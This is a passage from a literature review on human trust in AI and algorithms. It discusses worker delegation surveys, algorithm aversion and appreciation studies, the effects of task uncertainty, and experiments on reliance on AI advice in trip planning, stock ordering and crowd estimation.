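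People who wanted an AI to do most or all of a task could select "repetitive or tedious" as a reason, but Wheeler and colleagues do not report how many did. In their study, people wanted the AI to do the scheduling itself in 76.8 percent of comments on scheduling appointments, but wanted support or collaboration in 91.9 percent of comments on emotional distress. Even for scheduling, one person wanted the AI to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Someone who keeps final approval can delegate a routine task like this without much trust in the AI, because checking a proposed time takes a few seconds.

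### Repetitive work in surveys of workers

In the largest of these surveys, *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations how much they would want an AI to take over particular tasks from their own jobs. For 46.1 percent of the 844 tasks, the average answer was above the midpoint of the scale. Workers who were at least moderately in favour of automating a task selected freeing up time for high-value work as a reason in 69.4 percent of cases and repetitiveness in 46.6 percent.

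The second figure alone cannot show whether workers prefer to hand over repetitive tasks, because Shao and colleagues collected these reasons only from people who favoured automation. If 46.6 percent of the tasks that people wanted to keep were also repetitive, which is unlikely but possible, repetitiveness would make no difference to what workers want to automate.

The evidence on distrust comes from a different question, about how workers imagined using AI in their daily work. Twenty-eight percent expressed fears or other negative feelings, and 45 percent of those people, or about one worker in eight overall, mentioned a lack of trust in AI's accuracy, capability or reliability. The question was about AI at work in general, so the answers do not show whether workers trust it less with novel tasks.

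Workers were somewhat less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (ρ = −0.28) and tasks where they worried about losing their jobs (ρ = −0.22). In arts, design and media, only 17.1 percent of tasks scored above the midpoint. One worker in that sector wanted AI to make the workflow less repetitive and tedious, but added, "No content creation." Editing was the only occupation in which workers mostly considered human involvement essential. Much of an editor's work is routine in that they have done it many times before, which suggests that people sometimes want to keep familiar work when it depends on their judgement.

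Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, studied tedium more closely by surveying 202 workers about 171 tasks. They drew on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs" to measure how pointless a task feels, for example by asking whether anything important would change if the worker stopped doing it. Desire for automation was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale for each standard deviation increase in pointlessness.

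The tasks that felt most pointless tended to be routine, such as processing loan applications. But the estimate of 0.39 comes from comparing different workers' ratings of the same task, so it cannot simply reflect a preference for automating routine tasks. Workers who saw less point in a task were more willing to hand it over than others who did the same task. The task may also be more routine for them, perhaps because they have done it for longer.

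Workers also thought that an AI would need less of their help with the tasks they found pointless, which may reflect trust in its ability. But they also cared less about precision or explanations in these tasks and wanted an AI that was fast, simple and decisive, which looks more like indifference to the quality of the work.

AI may not come first to the tasks people most want to hand over. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, an earlier analysis of the same group of workers, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that people associated the tasks most exposed to AI with more creativity, happiness and autonomy than other tasks. If workers avoid a new tool for such tasks because they enjoy the work, their employer could easily conclude that they distrust the tool.

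### Boredom, low stakes, ownership or trust

A preference for delegating routine work is compatible with at least four explanations, which make different predictions about less typical tasks.

| Explanation | Why people hand over routine work | What they would do in a less typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom | It is tedious | Hand over a novel task that is tedious, such as comparing two long versions of an unfamiliar contract |
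| Low stakes | A mistake would do little harm | Keep a routine task where mistakes are serious, such as recording a patient's vital signs |
| Ownership | It says little about who they are | Keep a routine task that is personal, such as a yearly letter to an old friend |
| Trust | They expect the AI to do it well | Hand over a novel task once they have good reason to expect the same there |

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, compared similar explanations before ChatGPT existed. In one version of their survey, about 500 people each considered doing one task from a list of 100 themselves. They rated their motivation, the task's difficulty and risk, and their trust in an AI, then chose how much of the task an AI should do. Trust in the AI's ability had the strongest correlation with that choice (r = .52). People wanted less AI involvement in tasks that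 require social skills (r = −.30) or creativity (r = −.22). Unlike in the email study, the effort required had no significant correlation with the choice.

These results give the trust gradient some support. People trusted AI less with tasks that require creativity or social skills, and novel requests often require both. But one question about risk was whether a "complex or unpredictable" situation was likely to make the task fail, which is close to outcome uncertainty, and the answers had no significant correlation with how much people wanted to delegate. If people are less willing to delegate novel tasks, the reason may be the skills those tasks require more than their unpredictability.

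In one comparison from the survey, ownership appeared to outweigh both trust and stakes. People gave AI similar trust ratings for reading bedtime stories to their child (3.2 out of 5) and scheduling an important business meeting (3.6), and they thought failure would matter less with the stories. Yet they wanted much less AI involvement in the stories (1.8 on a scale from 1 to 4) than in the meeting (3.0), presumably because they enjoy reading to their children. Only about five people rated each task, so this is an illustration more than a finding, but bedtime stories are a good example of a routine that many parents would not want to hand over.

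The correlation of .52 probably overstates the role of trust in everyday decisions. People rated their trust and stated their preference in the same short questionnaire, and someone who likes the idea of an AI doing a task may answer both questions favourably. The link between trust ratings and actual use was much weaker in the studies Patton collected.

The later surveys have a different problem with their wording. Shao, Ghia, Wheeler and their colleagues all asked what people would want if an AI could do the task completely. This sets aside much of the doubt about whether the AI can do it, which is what the trust gradient is about. A manager might want an AI to write a difficult regulatory analysis if it could, and still refuse to use the draft that an actual assistant produces. These questions better show which tasks people would like to be rid of than which drafts they would send. That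 is useful to someone deciding what kind of assistant to build, as long as they don't treat it as a forecast of use.

People's accounts of what they already do can also differ from the records, as the email study suggested. Anthropic (2025), the company behind the chatbot Claude, had Claude interview 1,250 professionals about AI in their work. In the interviews, 65 percent said AI mainly helped them with tasks and 35 percent said it mainly did tasks for them. In the company's records of conversations with Claude, the shares were 47 and 49 percent. The interviews and the records cover different people, and users may revise a text after the conversation ends, so the gap does not prove that anyone misreported. But 69 percent of the general workers mentioned a social stigma around using AI at work, which gives people a reason to play down how much they delegate.

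Most of the general workers wanted to delegate routine tasks and keep the ones that define their professional identity, which is again a matter of ownership. The answers of the 125 scientists in the sample fit the trust gradient more closely. They used AI for writing manuscripts and debugging code, but not for generating hypotheses or designing experiments. Ownership does not seem to be the main reason, because 91 percent wanted more AI help with their research. Trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79 percent of the interviews.

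Even so, this may be a judgement about the systems of 2025 more than about novelty, and some of the scientists were describing how hard the output is to check. A mathematician said that AI saved no time because verifying its output took so long. That would be just as good a reason to avoid AI for a routine calculation that was equally hard to check.

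## Choosing between a person and an algorithm

Psychologists and marketing researchers have run experiments that offer people a person or an algorithm for the same task and compare how they respond. Most of the experiments date from before ChatGPT, and the algorithm is usually a forecasting formula or a recommendation system. These experiments provide the best evidence that trust depends on how predictable a task is, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers compared tasks that seem objective or subjective, have certain or uncertain outcomes, and feel impersonal or personal, rather than comparing routine requests with novel ones.

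*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. This comparison does not fit the pattern of greater trust in AI on routine tasks, since forecasting was routine for the professionals and presumably new to most of the others. Experience may have raised the professionals' confidence in themselves more than their trust in the algorithm.

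### Objective and subjective tasks

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, argue that people's willingness to use an algorithm depends on how objective the task seems. An objective task involves measurable facts, whereas a subjective one is open to interpretation and depends on opinion or intuition. Their four laboratory studies had more than 1,400 participants, and their two field studies had more than 56,000.

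In one laboratory study, participants rated how much they trusted a qualified person or an algorithm with 26 tasks. They trusted the person more with 20 of them (77 percent), according to *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026), which repeated the exercise with language models. The exceptions included forecasting the weather, analysing data and giving directions, which people consider fairly objective.

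One of the field studies used four Facebook ads, which offered dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), the researchers' own summary, reports that 2.1 percent of people clicked on the ad for human dating advice and 0.5 percent on the ad for algorithmic dating advice. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8 and 1.6 percent. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes the other field study, which advertised only algorithmic dating advice. More people clicked when the ad included the claim that objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose whom to date.

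A click shows interest in a service, but people who click may not follow its advice. Dating and investing also differ in ways other than objectivity, so the first field study cannot show which difference mattered.

A laboratory experiment avoids the second problem by giving everyone the same task. Participants could rely on an algorithm to predict the future value of a stock index. Some read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that they depend on feelings and intuition. Average reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second.

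The two descriptions may also have changed how predictable stock prices seemed, since a market that follows indicators sounds easier to forecast than one that follows moods. If participants reasoned this way, the result would be close to direct support for the trust gradient. But another part of the experiment suggests that beliefs about machines mattered more. Participants who first read about algorithms that create art and music and understand emotions relied on the algorithm almost as much when feelings supposedly drove prices (0.36) as when indicators did (0.40). Reading about such algorithms is no reason to think the stock market is more predictable, so it probably changed these participants' beliefs about what algorithms can do.

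Castelo and colleagues also report that people relied more on algorithms for tasks they had experience with. Their examples are film recommendations on Netflix and directions on a phone, where people are used to having an algorithm do the task. The finding therefore doesn't show that people rely more on AI for routine requests. The project manager in the email study could have written the quarterly report many times without ever having used AI for it.

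In a more recent survey, *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, Michel and Siegrist (2026) asked 923 Swiss adults how much of each of 17 tasks an AI should do, on a scale from 0 (all human) to 100 (all AI). The average was 47 for writing a nonfiction book, 39 for a newspaper article and 29 for a novel. People also rated writing a nonfiction book as the most objective of these three tasks and writing a novel as the least.

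How routine a task is does not explain that order well. People wanted more AI involvement in a nonfiction book than in a newspaper article, even though a journalist may write an article every day and a book is a much less predictable project. Objectivity doesn't fully explain the order either. People considered court judgments about as objective as nonfiction books (63 and 62 out of 100) but gave court judgments the lowest score for AI involvement, 22, probably because they also considered mistakes in court much riskier.

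Across the 17 tasks, the simple correlation between average objectivity and average AI involvement is only about 0.36. Objectivity is a strong predictor (β = 0.8) when the analysis holds risk constant. The simple correlation is weaker because many tasks that people considered objective, such as medical diagnosis, were also risky, and higher risk went with less AI involvement (β = −0.7). With so few tasks, a different list could change these figures considerably.

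Michel and Siegrist point out that people can judge a song or a novel by whether they like it, but few can tell whether a medical diagnosis is right. Yet people wanted slightly less AI involvement in writing novels than in making diagnoses, even though they also saw less risk in the novels. This suggests that the difficulty of checking AI's work is not the main reason people reject AI.

Not all language tasks are subjective. *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task* (2022) reports that people favoured algorithmic advice when finding associations between words. The researchers had expected some aversion to it. They suggest that people treat the test as fairly analytical, perhaps because it involves confirming an answer more than generating new possibilities. Much office writing may be similar, for example when someone needs the right term for a contract clause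 and will recognise it on sight.

### Uncertain outcomes and near-perfect answers

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. In some of these, people made forecasts under different amounts of uncertainty and could use either their own predictions or an algorithm's. The algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, according to Chicago Booth, Dietvorst's business school. People still became more likely to choose their own predictions as uncertainty increased, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

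Dietvorst and Bharti attribute this to diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and being off by 12. This makes people willing to risk a very bad forecast for a chance at a near-perfect one.

Suppose an algorithm always misses by 4, while a person is exactly right half the time and misses by 9 the other half. The algorithm has the smaller average error, 4 against 4.5. But if an error feels only as bad as its square root, the ranking changes:

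- Algorithm: √4 = 2
- Person: (√0 + √9)/2 = 1.5

Now suppose the task is more predictable, so the algorithm always misses by 0.25, while the person misses by 0 or 4 with equal chance. The algorithm's felt error is √0.25 = 0.5 and the person's is (√0 + √4)/2 = 1, so someone choosing between them would choose the algorithm.

*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) also describes diminishing sensitivity more generally, with penalties of the form e^α, where e is the size of the error and α is between 0 and 1. The square root is the case where α = 0.5. A lower α means that people care more about whether a prediction is exactly right and less about how far off it is. In the first example, the person wins whenever α is below about 0.85, so even slightly diminishing sensitivity is enough. In the second example, the person wins only if α is below 0.25.

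Uncertainty has this effect only if it reduces the algorithm's chances of a near-perfect answer more than the person's. If every miss in the first example were 16 times smaller, the algorithm would always miss by 0.25 and the person by 0 or about 0.56, and the person would still be preferred. The second example comes out differently because the algorithm has improved much more than the person. Such a difference is plausible for many predictable tasks, where a good algorithm can get nearly everything right and people still make slips. When chance plays a large part, even the best algorithm is rarely exactly right, and people can hope that their own guess will be exactly right.

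Some of the evidence for this explanation comes from experiments without a human forecaster. When people chose between two forecasting models with the same average performance, they preferred the one with the better chance of a perfect or near-perfect forecast. In one experiment they paid more to upgrade to such a model, although their expected earnings were no higher. A general dislike of machines cannot explain this preference, because both options were models.

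Dietvorst's 16 newer studies show how strong the wish to be exactly right can be. In one, 250 people saw 35 flowers, each with 0 to 5 spotted petals, and predicted the number of spotted petals on the next flower. The average was 3.2, the median 4 and the most common number 5. Predicting 4 would give the smallest average error, but 68 percent of participants predicted 5 or a number within half a petal of it. Confusion probably doesn't explain this, because in two similar studies the participants who did better on a short numeracy test were more likely to predict the most common value. Dietvorst mentions several possible explanations, including that some participants may have thought they were being asked for the most likely outcome.

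Other experiments have found different effects of uncertainty. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* describes one in which people saw a system make a mistake when forecasting either stock or cryptocurrency prices. They trusted it slightly more afterwards if it had been forecasting cryptocurrency prices, the harder task (66.6 against 63.2). People may forgive mistakes more readily when they expect a task to be difficult. An experiment with an AI trip planner also found that uncertainty had the opposite effect to the one Dietvorst and Bharti report.

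Outcome uncertainty is a poor substitute for novelty. If Dietvorst and Bharti are right, a shop manager who has placed the weekly stock order hundreds of times may still reject a good algorithm for it, while a new employee should be happy to use one to fill in an unfamiliar template. It is also unclear what a perfect answer would be in most writing, since drafts are seldom simply right or wrong.

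### Capability and personal treatment

In the meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, which let them compare many more kinds of tasks than a single experiment can. They proposed that people prefer AI to humans only when AI seems more capable and the situation does not seem to require personal treatment. To test this, coders rated 93 situations, such as diagnosing cancer or screening job applicants, on both features.

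When the situation met both conditions, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 58 percent of the time in the first case and 36 percent in the second.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* includes a version of the analysis that splits the situations at the median rating for each feature. The last column shows the range in which Qin and colleagues expect 80 percent of new studies to fall. Positive numbers mean a preference for AI.

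| Perceived AI capability | Perceived need for personal treatment | Average effect (d) | Range for new studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.66 |
| High | High | −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.15 |
| Low | High | −0.40 | −1.15 to 0.35 |
| Low | Low | −0.70 | −1.87 to 0.46 |

The averages support the proposal, but the ranges are wide. Even in the first row, roughly a quarter of new studies would find a preference for humans. The need for personal treatment also seems to matter mainly when people think AI is capable. When they don't, they prefer humans for impersonal tasks too. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of running an experiment with human participants, which needs little personal treatment but which people don't yet expect AI to do well.

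This suggests that people in the email study who would refuse an AI draft of the regulatory analysis doubt that AI can do it well, since nothing about the request is personal. The letter to a retiring colleague differs because it seems to need a human, however routine it is. People can also disagree about how personal a task is. A recruiter may see screening applications as impersonal, while the applicants see their own as very personal.

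Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people often view AI as "impersonal and operating in a rote manner". This belief could lead people to trust AI more with standard requests, which they expect it to do well, than with requests that depend on unusual details, which they expect it to do badly. The difference in trust should then shrink as people see AI handle unusual requests well.

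Novel requests can be complicated or personal, and the two may affect trust differently. *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* reports an experiment in which about 600 people rated their trust in a human or an algorithmic judge. They trusted the human more overall (6.64 against 5.71). Emotional complexities in a case reduced trust in the algorithm further, but technical complexities made no detectable difference. If the same is true of office work, a novel request that is only technically difficult may not reduce trust in AI much.

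The meta-analysis also raises doubts about objectivity as an explanation. For the supplement, 13 coders rated how much logical reasoning each situation involved. People still preferred humans by 0.20 standard deviations when a situation involved a lot of reasoning and needed little personal treatment. Logical reasoning is not quite what Castelo and colleagues mean by objectivity, but the result fits their stock experiment, in which people's beliefs about what algorithms can do seemed to matter most.

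Qin and colleagues rely on coders' judgments to represent what participants thought. Some of the studies are more than 20 years old, and a coder who has seen recent AI may consider AI more capable than participants did at the time. The most recent articles in the analysis are from 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of that year. The results are therefore mostly about robots, recommendation systems and forecasting algorithms, and provide little evidence about software that can draft a whole email.

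Predicting sales is a useful test case because it is routine, impersonal and uncertain. MIT Sloan uses it as an example of a task for which people prefer AI. Chicago Booth uses a similar task, predicting next quarter's demand, to explain why managers might reject a better algorithm. Both accounts can be right if people's preference depends on who would do the task instead of the algorithm. People may prefer an algorithm to an unknown human forecaster but prefer their own judgement to both, especially if they have made such forecasts for years. With a writing assistant, the choice is usually between the AI and oneself, because a person who declines a draft has to write the email.

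### How large is the preference for humans today?

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 effects from 76,142 people and found an average preference for humans of only 0.21 standard deviations. Aversion to AI declined over the two decades covered, especially in judgements of its performance or competence, and was close to zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in more realistic studies. An experiment from 2015 may therefore exaggerate how reluctant people are to use AI at work now.

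If people used to distrust AI mainly on tasks it did badly, some of the differences in trust between tasks may have disappeared as AI improved. But the average preference can also be close to zero because people prefer AI for some tasks and humans for others. Zehnle and colleagues still find more negative responses to AI in areas such as transportation and public safety than in business and management.

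The two meta-analyses have conflicting results for robots. Qin and colleagues report a stronger preference for AI with physical robots than with algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that responses to robots were the most negative. Studies of robots differ from studies of algorithms in many other ways, including the tasks, so comparing them can easily mislead. Comparisons between personal and impersonal tasks have the same problem, so experiments that change one feature at a time, such as the stock experiment, are more convincing on this point.

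### From choosing an adviser to accepting a draft

People who choose between two advisers usually decide before they see any advice, so they rely on their expectations. In *Me vs. the machine?* (2025), 283 people rated their preferred source of advice on ten topics, from 0 (AI) to 100 (human). The average was 63, and only one topic, technology and software, fell below the midpoint, at 46. The preference for humans was strongest for dating and relationships. But people can react very differently when they read the responses themselves. In the four experiments in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), participants preferred AI responses to human ones and rated them as more compassionate.

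Someone using a writing assistant is closer to the second situation, since they can read the draft before sending it. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, tested how knowing the source of an answer affects people's judgement of it. The 349 British participants each judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct and earned £0.50 for each accurate judgement. One group thought the answers came from economists, another thought they came from AI chatbots, and a third did not know the source. Everyone who saw the same questions saw the same answers.

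Whether an answer was labelled as coming from a chatbot or an economist made no significant difference, either for questions with clear mathematical answers (p = 0.746) or for those that required judgement about matters such as policy (p = 0.418). The effect of the label also did not differ significantly between the two kinds of question (p = 0.440). Only about 36 percent of participants rated their trust in algorithms above 50 percent, but participants did not reject answers from chatbots more often than answers from economists.

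The experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Each combination of label and question type had fewer than 70 participants, and on the mathematical questions Antoniou could rule out only differences larger than about three quarters of an answer out of five. The "subjective" questions also had correct answers, on which at least 70 percent of academic economists agreed, so they were less subjective than whom to date or how to phrase an apology.

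Antoniou's model of these judgements is useful for thinking about drafts. In simplified notation, the preference for human answers is:

w × (H − A) + D

H and A are how good the reader thinks human and AI answers are on average, and D is any extra dislike of accepting an answer from an AI. The weight w is between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the reader can tell little about an answer's quality from reading it and has to go by the source, and close to 0 when the quality is obvious.

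For example, suppose a manager thinks human drafts are on average 10 points better than AI drafts and has no other objection to AI. The manager can easily judge a new draft against last quarter's report, so w might be 0.2 and the preference for a human draft only 2 points. The regulatory analysis is harder to check, so w might be 0.8 and the preference 8 points. The manager would be more reluctant to accept an AI draft of the analysis, even with the same opinion of AI in both cases.

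Antoniou's results do not rule this out. If participants thought chatbots were about as good at economics as economists, H − A was zero, and w had no difference to magnify. A better test would use tasks on which people expect AI to do worse than a person, and vary how easily they can check its answers.

People can also improve drafts, unlike forecasts. Bo and colleagues note that earlier experiments found people prefer human advice when they have less control over the decision. Editing gives a writer a lot of control. Someone who receives a forecast that is off by 4 may be unable to notice or correct the error, whereas a writer can fix a wrong date and keep the rest of the email. An imperfect draft is therefore more useful than an imperfect forecast, as long as the writer can tell which parts are wrong.

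## Trip planning with an AI adviser

In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024) asked 258 people to plan trips with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Unlike people who choose an adviser in advance, participants had to decide what to do with particular pieces of advice. The researchers varied how complicated the trips were and how predictable the travel conditions were. When trips were unpredictable, people switched from their own answer to the AI's more often, although the trust gradient would suggest less reliance on it. Their reported trust stayed about the same.

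### Three trips, two answers each

Participants looked at a map and tried to find the route that would take the least time and money. They chose a route, saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, and then chose again. Each person planned three trips and earned £0.20 for each correct answer. The AI recommended the right route for two of the trips and a wrong one for the other, in random order.

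Participants had to consider four, eight or twelve features, such as traffic and weather, depending on their group. Half planned a trip to take immediately and saw exact values. The other half planned a trip two weeks ahead and saw ranges or probabilities, such as a low chance of rain. This made six groups, and each person was in only one. Everyone first completed a tutorial, a practice trip and a quiz.

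After the third trip, participants filled in a standard questionnaire about their trust in the AI, including how competent and how understandable it seemed. The researchers measured reliance separately, from the choices people made before and after seeing the advice. Salimzadeh (2024) also reports the experiment in the dissertation *Living in the Age of AI*, which gives these averages, shown here as percentages:

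| Measure | Trip now | Trip in two weeks | 4 features | 8 features | 12 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's route after first disagreeing with it | 22 | 31 | 18 | 26 | 34 |
| Final choice matched the AI's | 60 | 54 | 62 | 54 | 55 |
| Final choice was correct | 72 | 60 | 79 | 58 | 61 |
| Final choice was correct after first disagreeing with the AI | 56 | 45 | 61 | 40 | 50 |
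| Accepted correct advice after a wrong first choice | 27 | 38 | 22 | 33 | 43 |
| Kept a correct first choice against wrong advice | 50 | 40 | 64 | 34 | 38 |

### More switching, less agreement

The first two rows seem to contradict each other. With uncertain trips, people were more likely to switch to the AI's route, yet their final choices matched it less often. The reason is that they disagreed with the AI more often to begin with. If people who already agreed with the AI kept their answer, the averages imply roughly the following for every 100 trips:

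- For trips now, people first disagreed with the AI on 51 and switched on 11 of those, which left 40 disagreements.
- For trips in two weeks, they first disagreed on 67 and switched on 21, which left 46.

The AI's advice therefore changed nearly twice as many answers when conditions were uncertain, but the final choices alone would suggest that people relied on it less. In a follow-up experiment, *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) had 256 people plan trips in pairs, and the pairs also disagreed with the AI more when trips were uncertain or complex.

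Salimzadeh and colleagues conclude that people also relied on the AI less appropriately when trips were uncertain. Part of their evidence is that people who first disagreed with the AI ended up with the right answer less often on these trips (45 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent). But this figure can also fall because people's own first answers get worse, even if they treat the AI's advice the same way. Suppose there are only two routes, and someone who disagrees with the AI on ten trips always keeps their own choice. If they are right on six of those trips with exact information and on three with vague information, their score drops from 60 to 30 percent.

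The last two rows of the table are more informative because they separate two kinds of mistake. With uncertain trips, people accepted more of the correct advice they needed, but they also seemed to give up more of their own correct answers. The second difference could be due to chance for uncertain trips, but not for complex ones. It is also based on little data, because each person received only one wrong recommendation. Together, the rows suggest that people became more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong.

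Too much reliance alone does not explain this result, because people would have done better on uncertain trips by following the AI every time. That strategy would have been right on 67 percent of trips, while people were right on 60 percent of uncertain trips and 72 percent of trips with exact information.

On trips that were both uncertain and had twelve features, however, people who first disagreed with the AI were right more often than people who had exact information about equally complex trips. Salimzadeh and colleagues suggest that the participants facing uncertain trips gave up some control and relied heavily on the AI. That would bring their accuracy closer to the AI's 67 percent without making them better at spotting a wrong recommendation.

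Neither uncertainty nor complexity had a significant effect on any part of the trust questionnaire. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized difference but could have missed a small one. Participants also couldn't compare different kinds of trips, so those with uncertain trips may have judged the AI more leniently, as people seemed to do when a system made a mistake about cryptocurrency prices. Even so, the experiment provides no evidence that trust falls as outcomes become harder to predict.

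### Losing confidence in one's own answer

Salimzadeh and colleagues think people switched more because they became less sure of their own choices. This fits the idea that reliance depends on trust minus self-confidence, since people who lost self-confidence would follow the AI more even if their trust in it stayed the same.

The researchers did not measure confidence during the task, but others have. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, people made a decision, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and could change it after seeing an AI's advice. Each point of lost confidence made them about 0.49 percentage points more likely to change their answer. At that rate, a 30-point drop would make them about 15 percentage points more likely to do so.

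Trust often explains less of the variation in how far people follow an AI's advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that it explained 5.8 percent among dermatologists. Those with more trust were more likely to accept correct advice when their own answer was wrong, but less likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong.

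People who are unsure of their own answer are also in a poor position to check someone else's. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes an experiment in which some participants saw an AI's advice only if they asked for it. When they asked, they were more likely to follow the advice than participants who were shown it automatically, whether it was correct or incorrect. The researchers infer that people asked when they were unsure. A writing assistant that offers a draft only when the user clicks may have the same problem, since the people who click may be the least able to judge the draft.

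### Counting crowds and linking words

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) of the University of Georgia measured confidence and reliance in the same experiments, reported in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*. They asked about 1,500 people in three experiments to estimate the size of crowds in photographs, which ranged from 15 to 5,000 people. Participants made a guess, received advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm or the average of 5,000 other people, and guessed again.

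The researchers measured reliance as weight on advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance they could have moved:

weight on advice = |final guess − first guess| / |advice − first guess|

Someone who guesses 200, is told 300 and settles on 250 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring it, and 1 means adopting it completely.

In the first experiment, people were about 0.6 points less confident on a four-point scale when judging the larger crowds, and they put more weight on advice. The weight rose by about 0.13 when the advice supposedly came from other people and by about 0.17 when it supposedly came from an algorithm. Most of the increase therefore occurred with either source, as one would expect if people were mainly losing confidence in their own guesses. The small additional increase for algorithms appeared in all three experiments.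 Bogert and colleagues note that earlier studies had found either no such effect of difficulty or the opposite effect.

In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number. People gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, and the reduction was larger when the advice came from an algorithm. However, the published regression suggests that the difference in weight between good and bad advice nearly disappeared for the larger crowds. It is easier to see that 30 is wrong for a crowd of 15 than that 4,000 is wrong for a crowd of 2,000. Difficulty seems to have made people more willing to take advice and less able to reject bad advice.

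*Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, a later study by the same group, asked 154 people to find a word that connects three others, such as "ball" for "base", "room" and "bowling". Half of the advice was wrong but plausible, because the suggested word fitted two of the three. People changed their answer on 31 percent of questions when the advice supposedly came from an algorithm and on 18 percent when it supposedly came from other people. The difference appeared at every level of difficulty and for both good and bad advice. People were about as confident after bad advice from an algorithm as after good advice from other people.

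The group with the algorithm also gave fewer correct answers (66.5 against 79.7 percent), but the gap existed before people saw the advice on each question. The published counts imply that about 59 percent of first answers were correct in the algorithm group, compared with 73 percent in the other group, and that advice then improved the results by about 8 and 7 percentage points respectively. In Terry College of Business' *Did my computer say it best?*, Aaron Schecter, one of the researchers, stops short of saying that the advice made people worse, and these counts support his caution.

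The algorithm group also had more reason to change their first answers, because those answers were worse. After the researchers took this into account, the odds of a change were still about 1.9 times higher in the algorithm group. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will accept an algorithm's suggestions about words, including bad ones, but weak evidence that they would have done better with the same suggestions from a person.

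### Ordering bread and planning deliveries

A shop's regular stock order is a routine task with an uncertain outcome. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) had 609 people manage an imaginary bread shop. For 30 of the daily orders, most participants entered their own order and then received an AI's recommendation. Daily demand ranged from 450 to 550 loaves for some participants and from 50 to 950 for others.

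People followed the AI on 48.3 percent of days when demand was highly uncertain and on 37.5 percent when it was not. But trust, which started at about 4.4 on a seven-point scale in both groups, fell to 3.8 in the uncertain shop and rose to 4.8 in the predictable one. The trust ratings are the best experimental support so far for the idea that people trust AI less when results are hard to predict, though a forecast of use based on them would have got the direction wrong.

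Both changes make sense. When demand is erratic, even the best possible order often leaves the shop with unsold bread or empty shelves, which makes the AI look bad. Erratic demand also makes it harder to manage without the AI, whereas someone who knows that demand stays close to 500 can order 500 loaves without help. Always following the AI would have raised profits by about 3 percent in the predictable shop and 27 percent in the uncertain one.

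The result for use contradicts Dietvorst and Bharti's finding that people avoid algorithms more as uncertainty increases. This may be because the bread sellers' bonus depended on their total profit. Over many days, good average performance may matter more to people than the chance of getting a single order exactly right.

Experience could also change these patterns. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 dissertation from Eindhoven, includes an experiment in which people planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks. The experiment varied the AI's performance, how the AI was presented and how uncertain the task was. Across the dissertation's studies, trust and reliance developed differently over time, and people became more tolerant of errors as they got used to a system. People could also keep acting on their early experiences, and so rely too much or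 too little on the AI after its performance changed. These conclusions concern repeated use in general, not task uncertainty, but they suggest that findings from three trips may not hold over months of use.

### Uncertainty people face and uncertainty they are told about

In both the trip and the bread experiments, the uncertainty was in the task. A system can also display how uncertain its answer is, which seems to have the opposite effect on reliance. In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) asked 240 people to predict health insurance costs with an AI's help. Participants relied less on its predictions when they received information about uncertainty.

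The difference between people's trust in the AI and their self-confidence can explain the contrast. Vague information about traffic makes it harder for people to choose a route themselves, so it lowers their self-confidence. A warning attached to a prediction gives them a reason to doubt the AI, so it lowers their trust. This is an inference, since no single experiment compared vague traffic information with warnings.

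People using a chatbot notice both kinds of uncertainty. *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?* (2025) studied people planning long-term personal projects with ChatGPT. Some of their doubts were about the task, such as where to start and whether the plan was feasible. Others came from ChatGPT's answers, which did not always fit the person's circumstances.

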